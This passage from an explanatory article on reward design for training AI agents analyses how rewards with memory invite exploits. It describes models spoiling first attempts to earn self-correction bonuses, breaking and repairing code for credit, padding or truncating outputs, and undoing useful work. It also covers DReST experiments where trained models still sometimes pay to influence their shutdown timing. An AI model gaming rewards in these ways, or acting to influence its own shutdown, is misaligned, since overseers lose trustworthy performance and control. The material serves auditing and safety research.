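The last column uses a softened minimum, which is a weighted sum with the largest weights on the lowest scores. Every step loses credit because the answer was wrong, and the first wrong step loses the most. An exact minimum would give −0.70 to each of steps 1 to 7 and nothing to the last two, and padding can't raise an exact minimum. Either form needs its own reward memory, which is roughly the lowest score so far.

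Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also rewarded correct answers. By step 80, the average score over five maths benchmarks was about 30%, against 39.5% for the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3% with process rewards alone, similar to the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone.

Using the minimum step reward creates the opposite incentive, to write very little, because the easiest way to avoid a weak step is to write hardly any steps. In every run that relied on process rewards alone, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the main run this began at training step 270. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for the polite opening could not reflect that nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues saw a related exploit when they compared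 each step's reward with an average per step. That comparison penalised answers with many steps, and the model put its entire solution into one very long step. An auditor should therefore try merging and deleting steps as well as adding them.

Using the exact minimum also means that steps after a serious mistake don't change the process reward unless one scores even lower, so only the reward for a correct answer encourages the model to recover.

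Adding correct-answer rewards for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average benchmark score to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5% and those trained with the other two rewards scored 60%. Without AMC23, all three averages are between 45% and 46%. The stability is better evidence for the mixture than the score is, but it depended on how the rewards were weighted. When the researchers doubled the process rewards on a different model, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive answers that the answer checker had marked correct. Giving such answers no reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

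### Spoiling the first attempt

Developers also want models that can find and fix their own mistakes. In the simplest setup, the model answers a question, reads an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) found that ordinary training on this setup didn't teach correction. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as correcting does. The paper's method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ for improvement, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores for the first and second attempts, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

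Adding up everything a run earns gives

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the first attempt has a negative weight, so a model that can answer correctly earns more reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

| First attempt, second attempt | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
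| Wrong, right | 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 0.5 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and used 10. At 10, a model that could answer correctly both times would get a higher expected reward by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong, even if it then corrected the answer only one time in five, since $0.2 \times 11 = 2.2$.

Whether training teaches this depends on which attempt gets credit for the bonus. If later rewards count towards the first attempt with a discount of $\gamma$, its credit is

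$$r_1 + \gamma\,[\,r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\,] = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2,$$

so spoiling can pay once $\gamma\alpha$ exceeds 1. SCoRe sets $\gamma = 0$. The first attempt then gets credit for $r_1$ and nothing else, and a deliberately wrong answer simply loses 1. By this reasoning, SCoRe's credit assignment blocks the exploit, even though its total reward would encourage it.

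The same choice changes how the bonus affects the second attempt, when $r_1$ is already fixed. If the first attempt was wrong, the second earns 11 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first was right, the second earns 1 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the ordinary reward for the second attempt by 11, and it doesn't favour correcting a wrong answer over keeping a right one.

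The results fit this analysis. On the MATH benchmark, first attempts were correct 60.0% of the time with and without the bonus, while second attempts were correct 64.4% of the time with it and 62.6% without it. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the original model's, at 52.4% against 53.7%, a difference of only about two problems out of 164.

A single network writes both attempts, so training the second can still change the first. Kumar and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the highest training reward, and if that figure includes the bonus, the selection favours models with bad first attempts. The larger danger is that somebody copies the bonus into training code that adds up rewards in the usual way. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight on the first attempt would then be −9. The only experiment Kumar and colleagues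 report with a nonzero discount, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$, gives a positive weight of 0.2, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

### Cases where models did spoil it

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warned that paying only for the difference between attempts invites a model to make its first attempt worse, and then saw it happen. Their method, CoCoS, scores each program by the share of tests it passes and gives the whole run

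$$R = w\,r_1 + (r_2 - r_1).$$

With $w = 0$, the model often learned to lower $r_1$ to increase the difference between the two attempts' rewards. With $w = 1$, only the second attempt counted, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. The final setting was $w = 0.5$.

That value reduces the incentive to spoil the first attempt but doesn't remove it. The reward becomes $r_2 - 0.5\,r_1$, which gives 0.5 for two correct attempts and 1 for a wrong attempt followed by a correct one. CoCoS also credits both attempts with the whole of $R$, so it lacks SCoRe's protection. Its first attempts still don't look spoiled. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B got 45.0% of them right on a coding benchmark, close to the 46.4% for a variant that optimised only the second attempt.

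One likely reason is that such small models are bad at recovering from a wrong first answer. Before training, when this model's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases. Spoiling the first answer earns more than answering correctly twice only if the model then recovers more than half the time, and a model that mostly repeats itself doesn't. A more capable model could, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a bonus that was harmless on a model of this size will be harmless on a larger one.

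Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that the exploit also appeared in their own code. They train a model to keep correct answers under pressure and give up wrong ones. The model answers a question, argues against its own answer, rules on whether the opposing answer is right, and then commits to a final answer. Their published reward gives 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A correct final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if the first answer and the opposing answer were both wrong, since the model then has to find the right answer by itself.

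Doubling a reward after a wrong first answer looks like an invitation to give one, so it is worth adding up.

| First answer | Opposing answer | Final answer | Total, with a correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Either | Right | $1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | $0 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.4$ |
| Wrong | Right | Right | $0 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ |

Spoiling the first answer can at best break even, and it earns less if the opposing answer turns out to be right or the model fails to recover. But the rewards leave no safety margin, so lowering the reward for the first answer from 1 to 0.9, or raising the doubled reward from 2 to 2.1, would make spoiling the best strategy whenever the model expects its opposing answer to be wrong.

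Abbasloo and Cheng ran three controls. They compared first-answer accuracy between training methods at the same number of steps and found that their method didn't lower it. They also measured how often the final answer copied the opposing one. That rate fell from 69.3% when only the first answer earned a reward to about 40% when the ruling earned one too. Finally, they checked that models weren't earning reward through malformed output. They point out that a model that rejects every challenge would pass all three controls, so the reward includes a separate penalty for rejecting a correct challenge and ending up wrong.

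Training raises first-answer accuracy anyway, so the average can rise even if the model is spoiling some first attempts. To detect this, the auditor needs to compare it with a model trained for the same number of steps without the bonus. One result in the same paper shows how hard such comparisons can be to interpret. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe at $\alpha = 10$. Its first answers on SAT maths questions were right 66.7% of the time, while the models trained by other methods scored between 82% and 85%. About 5% of its first attempts during training were malformed, against under 2% for the others. Spoiling could explain these differences, but SCoRe's first stage is designed to keep first answers close to those of the original model, which scored 45.0%. Results also varied widely between training runs, so the figures don't establish whether the model was spoiling its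 first attempts.

### Why the bonus can't have it both ways

An improvement bonus is nearly a potential-based reward, with the quality of the current answer as the potential. What's missing is the first change. Before the model has written anything, the potential is 0, so a correct first attempt should earn $\alpha r_1$. Including that term makes the total

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha r_1 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2,$$

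and spoiling the first attempt now always costs 1.

The repair also removes the special reward for correcting mistakes. If wrong-then-right earns a higher total than right-then-right, a capable model can gain reward by spoiling its first attempt. If it doesn't, the reward does not favor correcting a mistake over avoiding one, which is the problem Kumar and colleagues started with. No choice of totals for the whole run avoids both problems. A designer can instead restrict credit as SCoRe does, or train the model to correct a collection of mistakes it had no part in choosing. However, Kumar and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those but worse at correcting their own.

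### Breaking code and repairing it

A coding agent works on software that already does something, so there is an earlier level of quality to measure a fall against. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use this to reward progress during long programming tasks. After every change to the code, a copy of the environment runs the tests in the background. For bug fixes, the potential is

$$\Phi = p - 0.1 \cdot [\,b > 0\,] - 0.5\,b,$$

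where $p$ is the share of the target tests that the agent has fixed, $b$ is the share of previously passing tests that it has broken, and the bracket is 1 if it has broken any. The agent earns 0.2 times each change in this potential.

Suppose the agent breaks 20 of 200 working tests and then repairs them. Breaking them lowers the potential by $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which gives a penalty of 0.03, and repairing them gives a reward of 0.03. The agent gains nothing overall, and the penalty comes first. A deliberately bad first answer avoids this kind of penalty because there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

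Cancellation protects against loops but not against a potential that ranks outcomes badly. An agent that fixes every target test and breaks every other test ends with a potential of $1 - 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so this outcome counts as progress under the process reward. The reward for completing the task, which is 0 in that case, has to make up for this.

A second term gives a reward of up to 0.05 for finding the relevant files. Each relevant file counts once, so rereading it adds no reward. There is no penalty for opening irrelevant files, so an agent could get the full 0.05 by opening everything. The reward is small enough that this probably doesn't matter.

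For tasks where the agent writes a whole program from scratch, Cui and colleagues use a different rule. The potential is the number of passing tests, and they limit how much any one step can earn or lose:

$$\text{reward} = 0.1 \times \text{clip}(\text{change in passing tests},\ -6,\ +3).$$

A step can lose at most 0.6 and earn at most 0.3. Limits like these can again let an agent profit from breaking and repairing the same code, because the rewards no longer add up to the change in the potential. I calculated the following example from the published settings; the researchers did not observe it. An agent that breaks 30 passing tests in one step loses 0.6 instead of 3. If it then repairs three tests per step for ten steps, it earns 0.3 each time, or 3 in total. It has then gained 2.4 for returning the code to its original state.

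Training doesn't use that sum directly, though. Each step gets credit for its own reward plus 0.2 times the later ones, discounted by 0.9 per step. For the step that breaks the tests, this gives

$$-0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10}) = -0.6 + 0.35 = -0.25.$$

Even an endless series of repairs would add only 0.54, so the process credit for the step stays negative, though by a thin margin. With a factor of 0.25 instead of 0.2, breaking 63 tests and repairing them over 21 steps would give the breaking step positive credit. Steps just before the break can get positive credit more easily, because they share in the later rewards without taking the full penalty. With the published settings, the step immediately before the break gets +0.21, so training mildly encourages what led up to the sabotage even though it discourages the sabotage itself.

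The limit on gains also rewards padding, even without sabotage. Writing code that passes 30 more tests earns 0.3 if the agent does it in one step and 3 if it spreads the work over ten. The trained agents show no sign of padding. They used fewer turns than the original model on both whole-program benchmarks (72.6 against 78.7 and 90.2 against 107.3) and completed more of the work. It is unclear whether that would last under longer training.

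To keep large changes from dominating, a designer can shrink the potential instead of the reward. For example, using the square root of the number of passing tests makes each additional test worth less, but the differences still cancel around any loop. If the reward for a single step must be limited, the code can store the part of a loss that hasn't been deducted yet and subtract it from later gains. The stored amount adds another item to the reward memory and to the auditor's list.

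### Undoing useful work to match a baseline

Some designers penalize side effects so that an agent doesn't damage things outside its task description. The penalty needs a baseline, and a natural choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. This baseline is reward memory, because the current state alone doesn't determine it.

*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a vase on a conveyor belt to show what can go wrong. The agent's task is to take the vase off before it falls from the end and breaks. In the baseline nobody rescues the vase, so a rescued vase counts as a side effect. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, where it falls and breaks as it would have without the agent's help.

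Suppose the rescue earns 10 and the agent loses 1 for every step on which the vase is whole but would otherwise have been broken. With 20 such steps left, keeping the vase safe gives $10 - 20 = -10$ and doing nothing gives 0. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks two steps late, the total is 8. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 per step raises the total for keeping the vase safe to 8, which is better than doing nothing, but putting it back earns 9.8. With any positive penalty of this form, putting the vase back earns more than keeping it safe.

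The remedy in the paper's title is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent gets no penalty for keeping it safe. Putting it back now counts as a side effect, as long as the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the vase's fall.

A stepwise baseline also includes the agent's past mistakes. A robot that knocks over a plant receives a penalty. On the next step, doing nothing would leave the plant on the floor, so picking it up counts as a change and may bring a second penalty. An auditor can check for both faults with two scripted runs. In one, the agent finishes its task and then undoes it. In the other, it has an accident and cleans up. The first run should score worse than leaving the finished work alone, and the second should score better than leaving the mess.

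## Checking streaks, thresholds and quotas

A bonus for doing something several times in a row can make an agent do less of it overall. A search for positive reward cycles won't find this fault, because the agent does real work in every loop that earns reward.

### Three parcels in a row

At each step a robot receives a parcel, which is equally likely to be easy or hard. The robot can see which kind it has, and it may skip the parcel. If it tries to sort the parcel, it always succeeds with an easy one and has a 0.2 probability of success with a hard one. The designer wants it to sort as many parcels as possible. The reward is 1 for each sorted parcel, plus a bonus of 6 for three successes in a row. The reward memory is the count of successes towards the next bonus, which is 0, 1 or 2. A failure or a bonus resets the count to 0, and a skip leaves it unchanged.

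If the robot attempts everything, it succeeds on $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.6$ of its steps. It spends time at counts 0, 1 and 2 in the proportions 1 : 0.6 : 0.36, because it moves up from counts 0 and 1 with probability 0.6 and never stays at count 1 or 2. It is therefore at count 2 on $0.36/1.96 = 0.184$ of its steps, and earns the bonus on $0.6 \cdot 0.184 = 0.110$ of them. The average reward per step is $0.6 + 6 \cdot 0.110 = 1.26$.

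Now suppose the robot skips hard parcels whenever the count is 1 or 2. On average, the first success takes $1/0.6 = 1.67$ steps, and each of the two easy parcels after it takes 2 steps. A full streak therefore takes 5.67 steps and yields three parcels and a reward of 9, so the robot sorts $3/5.67 = 0.53$ parcels and earns a reward of $9/5.67 = 1.59$ per step.

| When the robot attempts hard parcels | Parcels sorted per step | Reward per step |
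|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 1.26 |
| At counts 0 and 1 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| At count 0 only | 0.53 | 1.59 |
| Never | 0.50 | 1.50 |

To check that no other policy does better, let $g$ be the average reward of the 1.59 policy, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be how much more future reward the robot can expect at counts 1 and 2 than at count 0. They satisfy

$$g = 0.6(1+h_1), \qquad g + h_1 = 0.5(1+h_2) + 0.5h_1, \qquad g + h_2 = 0.5 \cdot 7 + 0.5h_2,$$

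which gives $g = 1.59$, $h_1 = 1.65$ and $h_2 = 3.82$. With these values, the auditor can price each choice about a hard parcel.

| Count | Attempt | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.2(1 + 1.65) = 0.53$ | 0 |
| 1 | $0.2(1 + 3.82) = 0.96$ | 1.65 |
| 2 | $0.2 \cdot 7 = 1.40$ | 3.82 |

The policy already makes the better choice in every row. Attempting an easy parcel is worth 2.65, 4.82 and 7 at the three counts, always more than skipping it. When no single change of action helps at any count, the policy satisfies Bellman's optimality equation, and then no policy can earn a higher long-run average, including policies that randomise or remember more than the count. (The same policy is also best with discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$.)

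The robot sorts 12% fewer parcels than it could, but a manager who watches its success rate would see an improvement, from 60% of attempts to 82%.

Shrinking the bonus helps little. Any bonus above 0.69, which is less than the reward for a single parcel, makes the robot get more reward by skipping hard parcels at count 2, and above 1.86 it skips them at count 1 as well. Hiding the count from the robot makes things worse, because it then gets the most reward by skipping every hard parcel, and sorts only 0.50 parcels per step.

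A flat reward of 3 per parcel does work. The streak policy already earns that much per parcel (9 for every three), but now an attempt at a hard parcel adds $0.2 \cdot 3 = 0.6$ on average and risks nothing. Attempting every parcel earns 1.80, while skipping as before earns 1.59. A designer who wants to keep the bonus can instead make a skip reset the count, just as a failure does. Skipping then no longer protects the count, so the robot's best policy is to attempt every parcel.

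This assumes the designer cares only about the number of parcels. If a customer needed unbroken runs of three and valued them at 6, skipping would be the right choice.

### Where the next success changes in value

The streak is one case of a general pattern. Let $V(n,t)$ be the best expected future reward for an agent with $n$ successes so far and $t$ steps left. A success now is worth

$$\text{its immediate reward} + V(n+1,\,t-1) - V(n,\,t-1).$$

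This value doesn't depend on $n$ if every success earns the same amount and past successes don't affect the agent's opportunities. A quota makes the value jump. Suppose the robot earns 1 per parcel, plus a bonus of 5 if it sorts at least ten parcels in a shift. On the last step it can take one easy parcel, or open a jammed crate that yields three parcels with probability 0.25 and otherwise none.

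| Sorted so far | Easy parcel earns | Crate earns on average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | Easy parcel |
| 7 or 8 | 1 | 2 | Crate |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | Easy parcel |
| 10 or more | 1 | 0.75 | Easy parcel |

The robot gambles at 7 and 8, although the crate yields fewer parcels on average. Small changes to the example produce other distortions. If sorting also uses energy, and only the bonus makes that worthwhile, the robot stops once it has sorted ten parcels. If it can hold a parcel back until the next shift, it delays any parcel that no longer counts towards today's bonus. With nine sorted and a few seconds left, it has a reason to rush, because the tenth parcel is worth 6 even if it gets damaged.

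An auditor can compute such a table by working backwards from the deadline, then start test runs just below and just above each jump. Ordinary test runs may rarely end a shift at exactly 7 or 8.

Discounting can make an agent hurry even without a deadline. With $\gamma = 0.95$, taking ten extra turns to succeed reduces the credit for the success from 1 to 0.60. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies multi-turn language-model agents, reports that discounting led models to use fewer turns on easy, medium and hard tasks, and that accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

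Token limits are another common threshold. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose reward for a completed, correct solution of $n$ tokens is

$$R = 1 - \alpha \cdot \max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{n}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is a fixed allowance of tokens. This formula has a bend at $N$ but no jump, so one more token never costs much. Tokens below $N$ are free, and the model has no incentive to be brief there. The jump comes from a separate rule, which gives 0.5 to a run that solves the task but hits a limit on its length, turns or time. If $\alpha$ were 0.25, the reward for finishing would fall below 0.5 at about $7.4N$ tokens. A model that had solved the task but used more than that would earn more by running into a limit than by stopping, provided the limits allow runs that long. The paper doesn't report such behaviour, but comparing the two ways of ending takes only a minute.

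### What salespeople do with thresholds

Employers were paying people by threshold long before developers trained agents this way. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives the main theoretical result. In its model, an agent works over many periods, and the employer keeps a separate count of each kind of observable event, such as a sale or a complaint. The best pay scheme is linear in these counts, which means it pays a fixed amount for each event whatever came before, so the optimal reward is memoryless.

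Their explanation is partly that the agent has many ways to respond. Someone who can adjust their effort from day to day, knowing the totals so far, can exploit a complicated rule by working hard only when the next success is worth most. Under a linear rule, a success is worth the same every day. The exact result depends on the agent's attitude to a gamble not changing with wealth, and it doesn't cover aims that themselves depend on history.

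Software companies often pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their total sales in the quarter or year (Kwak, *The Cost of Comp Plans*, 2014). One schedule, quoted in *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), starts at 2% for sales of $100,000 and reaches 25% at $8 million.

Suppose a simpler schedule pays a commission of 5% on the first \$500,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. A salesperson who closes one \$500,000 deal this quarter and another next quarter earns \$50,000. If a 20% discount persuades the second customer to sign this quarter instead, the commissions are \$25,000 on the first deal and \$40,000 on the second. The salesperson gains \$15,000, while the employer loses \$100,000 of revenue and pays the extra commission.

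*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) measured how salespeople's pay affected the discounts they gave at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about \$350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later, and compared that with the discount. About three-quarters of sales closed on the last day of a quarter, and salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing paid them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue, which would be roughly \$170 million to \$220 million given the number and average size of the deals.

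One reader of Kwak's article, with 25 years in the industry, instead blamed managers, who push for sales at the end of each quarter and have to approve large discounts. That could explain much of the rush on the last day. It explains the main result less well, because managers pressure everyone at the same time, while Larkin compared discounts with each salesperson's gain from the timing. Kwak also points out that the scheme may still be worth its cost if it makes people work harder.

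Evidence from whole companies is broader but less direct, because company totals can't show whether salespeople moved deals or worked harder near the deadline. According to Steenburgh's summary, Oyer (1998) found across many industries that a firm's revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of its fiscal year and dip in the first. Among manufacturers, this pattern appeared on top of ordinary seasonal changes. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar rise in more recent data, a 35-year sample of US firms in which sales increased steadily from the first fiscal quarter to the fourth.

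Steenburgh studied that question using records of individual salespeople at one company and concluded that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder. Stanford GSB (2011) reports that another company's sales rose by \$1 million a month after it removed quotas. One problem with its old scheme was that people who had met their quota could hold back. A quota can therefore help or hurt, depending on how much control the agent has over timing and what it does after reaching the target.

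People also respond to thresholds in ways that a reward-maximising agent would not. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small retail teams whose commission rate jumped at certain daily totals, where moving sales between days was nearly impossible. Teams often finished exactly at those totals. A maximiser should avoid stopping there, because if one more sale wasn't worth the effort at the higher rate, the last few at the lower rate weren't either. The teams seem to have treated the totals as goals. An auditor can use research on pay as a list of distortions to look for, but shouldn't expect their sizes to carry over to trained agents.

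A threshold can also distort the decisions of the people who administer it. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms to study sales managers who had quotas of their own. Managers close to their quota had a personal incentive to keep poor performers and lower those employees' targets. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13% to 15% of such decisions. If a person or another model can adjust an agent's quota, the auditor should check what reward they get when the agent meets it.

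### A reward that counts on purpose

Some rewards use a count to remove a preference. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose making agents that don't resist being shut down by training them to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent should do its task as well as possible in the time it has, but not care how long that is.

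They define preference by behaviour. An agent that always picks a long run over a short one prefers the long run, while an agent that picks at random has no preference. A reward for random choice can't look at one run alone, because a single choice doesn't reveal whether it was random. Their reward function, DReST (short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), therefore groups many runs of the same task into a series and pays less for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run $i$ of the series, an agent that collects a coin of value $c$ earns

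$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equal.

With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, a perfect first run earns 1. In the second run, repeating the same length earns $0.9^{0.5} = 0.949$ and switching earns $0.9^{-0.5} = 1.054$. The agent can't observe or remember what it chose before, so it has to use the same probability $p$ of a long run each time. Its expected reward for the second run is

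$$\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right) \cdot 0.949 + 2p(1-p) \cdot 1.054,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. Thornley and colleagues prove the general result for any series of more than one run: every policy with the highest expected return chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

The first DReST experiments used small grid worlds with coins and a button that delays shutdown, so an agent could choose a shorter or longer run. Usefulness is the share of the coins available in a run of the chosen length that the agent collects. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 bits for a fixed choice to 1 bit for an even choice between two lengths. After 131,072 runs in the main grid, DReST agents scored 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness, while agents with an ordinary coin reward scored 0.20 and 0.94.

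Outside a grid world, the designer may not know $m$, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by it, varying one coin's value from a tenth to ten times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agent still chose its less frequent length at least 11% of the time.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With the training algorithm PPO, DReST raised neutrality from 0 to 0.75 and usefulness from 0.67 to 0.74. Results with another algorithm, A2C, were similar. They suggest that random choice kept the networks from overfitting to the training grids. They also trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B on written versions of the task. In 1,000 test cases, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose a worse coin.

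### Whether indifference carries over to resisting shutdown

Choosing a length at random is only a step towards an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, since an agent that resisted half the time would be no use. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between two lengths won't give anything up to make one more likely, just as someone who is happy to toss a coin has no reason to pay for a biased one. They call the full argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

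Newer experiments, also published as *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested DReST on two larger language models. In one test case, a model drafting a speech faces a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft scoring 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft scoring 9. It can spend effort to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Spending the effort raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score for each shutdown time, so a model that is indifferent to timing should not do it. The DReST training had included no choices between uncertain outcomes.

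| Model | Neutrality before → after | Average probability of paying before → after | Cases where paying was the likeliest choice before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.709 → 0.999 | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The effect carried over only in part. A fully neutral model would never pay, but the trained Qwen model would still pay in about 30% of cases if it picks answers according to its probabilities. In the controls where influencing shutdown improved the score for each shutdown time, Qwen correctly favoured influencing it. Llama became reluctant even then, so it may have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown in general.

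Researchers disagree about how much this reduces performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the case for needing them rests on assumptions nobody has yet defended well enough. The reported loss in the DReST experiments is small, but their usefulness score compares what an agent collects only with what was available in a run of the length it chose. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time and a perfect DReST agent averages 3, yet both score 1.0. Thornley and colleagues reply that deployed agents will mostly choose between uncertain outcomes, where indifference to timing needn't make them cut their work short. They haven't yet tested overall performance in such settings.

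### If the agent can see the count

DReST relies on hiding its reward memory from the agent, because its proof assumes the agent can't tell one run in the series from another. The returns below show how much depends on this assumption. They are for a series of 32 perfect runs with two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$. The papers don't report these returns, but they follow from the published formula.

| Policy | Total reward | Needs the record? |
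|---|---|---|
| Same length every time | 15.88 | No |
| Random choice, half and half | 32.70 | No |
| Alternate between the lengths | 32.87 | Yes |
| 21 runs of one length, then 11 of the other | 38.95 | Yes |

The last row shows the best possible plan for an agent that knows the count. The agent uses one length until the other has become very valuable, then switches. It never chooses at random, and it is no longer indifferent to the length of a run. If the 21 runs were long, then on the last run of the series a perfect short run earns 1.79 and another perfect long run earns 0.56. No later rewards depend on this choice, so the agent would prefer a short run in which it collected only a third of the available coins to a perfect long run. If the 21 runs were short, it would accept the same sacrifice to delay its shutdown.

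Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ if the designer can't estimate $m$ well, because a lower $\lambda$ penalizes repetition more and so keeps the choice random even when one length offers more. Lowering $\lambda$ also increases the reward an agent can gain by finding out the count. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the value Cullen and colleagues used for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing at random earns 35.3 over 32 runs, and the best plan that uses the count earns 93.0.

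A simple agent that starts every run afresh cannot follow such a plan. A language-model agent might, if files, timestamps or saved notes survive from one run to the next. Cullen and colleagues also updated Llama-3.2-3B eight times within each series, so in principle the model's weights could retain information about earlier choices. An auditor can test for leaks by training a separate classifier to predict the count from everything the agent observes at the start of a run. If the classifier does better than chance, the agent may also be able to predict the count, and the proof no longer applies.

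## Checking the events and stored values the reward relies on

Calculations about loops, bonuses and thresholds assume that the reward memory is correct. But in a running system, the memory changes whenever the labelling function reports an event. Labelling functions are sensors, classifiers or language models, and they make mistakes. An agent may also be able to cause those mistakes or change the stored values directly.

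### One wrong event

Suppose the coffee robot takes the direct run to the office, without coffee, and the coffee detector fires by mistake at (4,5).

| Step | Robot arrives at | True events | Reported events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,5) | none | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4,4) | {office} | {office} | $u_1 \to u_2$ | 1 |

The robot earns a reward of 1 without delivering anything. If the detector instead misses the coffee during a real delivery, the machine stays in $u_0$ and the robot earns 0.

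As in the earlier inspection example, the false alarm still has an effect after the detector recovers, because nothing returns the record to $u_0$ before the episode ends. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps and the robot spends 100 steps without fetching coffee. A memoryless reward of 1 for each report of coffee would be wrong on one step on average. The machine's record is wrong by the end with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, and is wrong for an average of 37 of the 100 steps.

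A missed event does less lasting damage in the coffee task, because a robot that can see the machine's state can go back and try again. For a streak counter, the worst error is a false report of failure, which resets the count to zero. An auditor therefore needs separate rates for missed events and falsely reported ones, and needs to know which of these errors the memory can recover from.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) measured the losses in two grid worlds. They trained ten agents in each world with correct reward machines and perfect detectors, then tested them with random errors. At a noise level of 10%, for example, each output of the labelling function had a 10% chance of losing one event or having it replaced by another.

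In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button that makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat the cookie. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in the first room show the agent what to collect and where. In both worlds the agent sees only the room it is in, so it relies on the record for everything else.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
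|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.28% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

Agents that failed in CookieWorld ran out of time after 500 steps, while every failure in SymbolWorld ended at a wrong symbol. If the detector misreads the instruction at the start, the machine moves to the state for a different task, and correct events afterwards don't return it to the right state. Failures in SymbolWorld took about as long as successes (20.6 steps against 20.5 at 30% noise), so an auditor couldn't find them by looking for unusually long episodes.

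SymbolWorld's success rates are high partly because random errors seldom fall on the reading that matters most. A high success rate under random noise therefore doesn't measure how much damage a single error can do.

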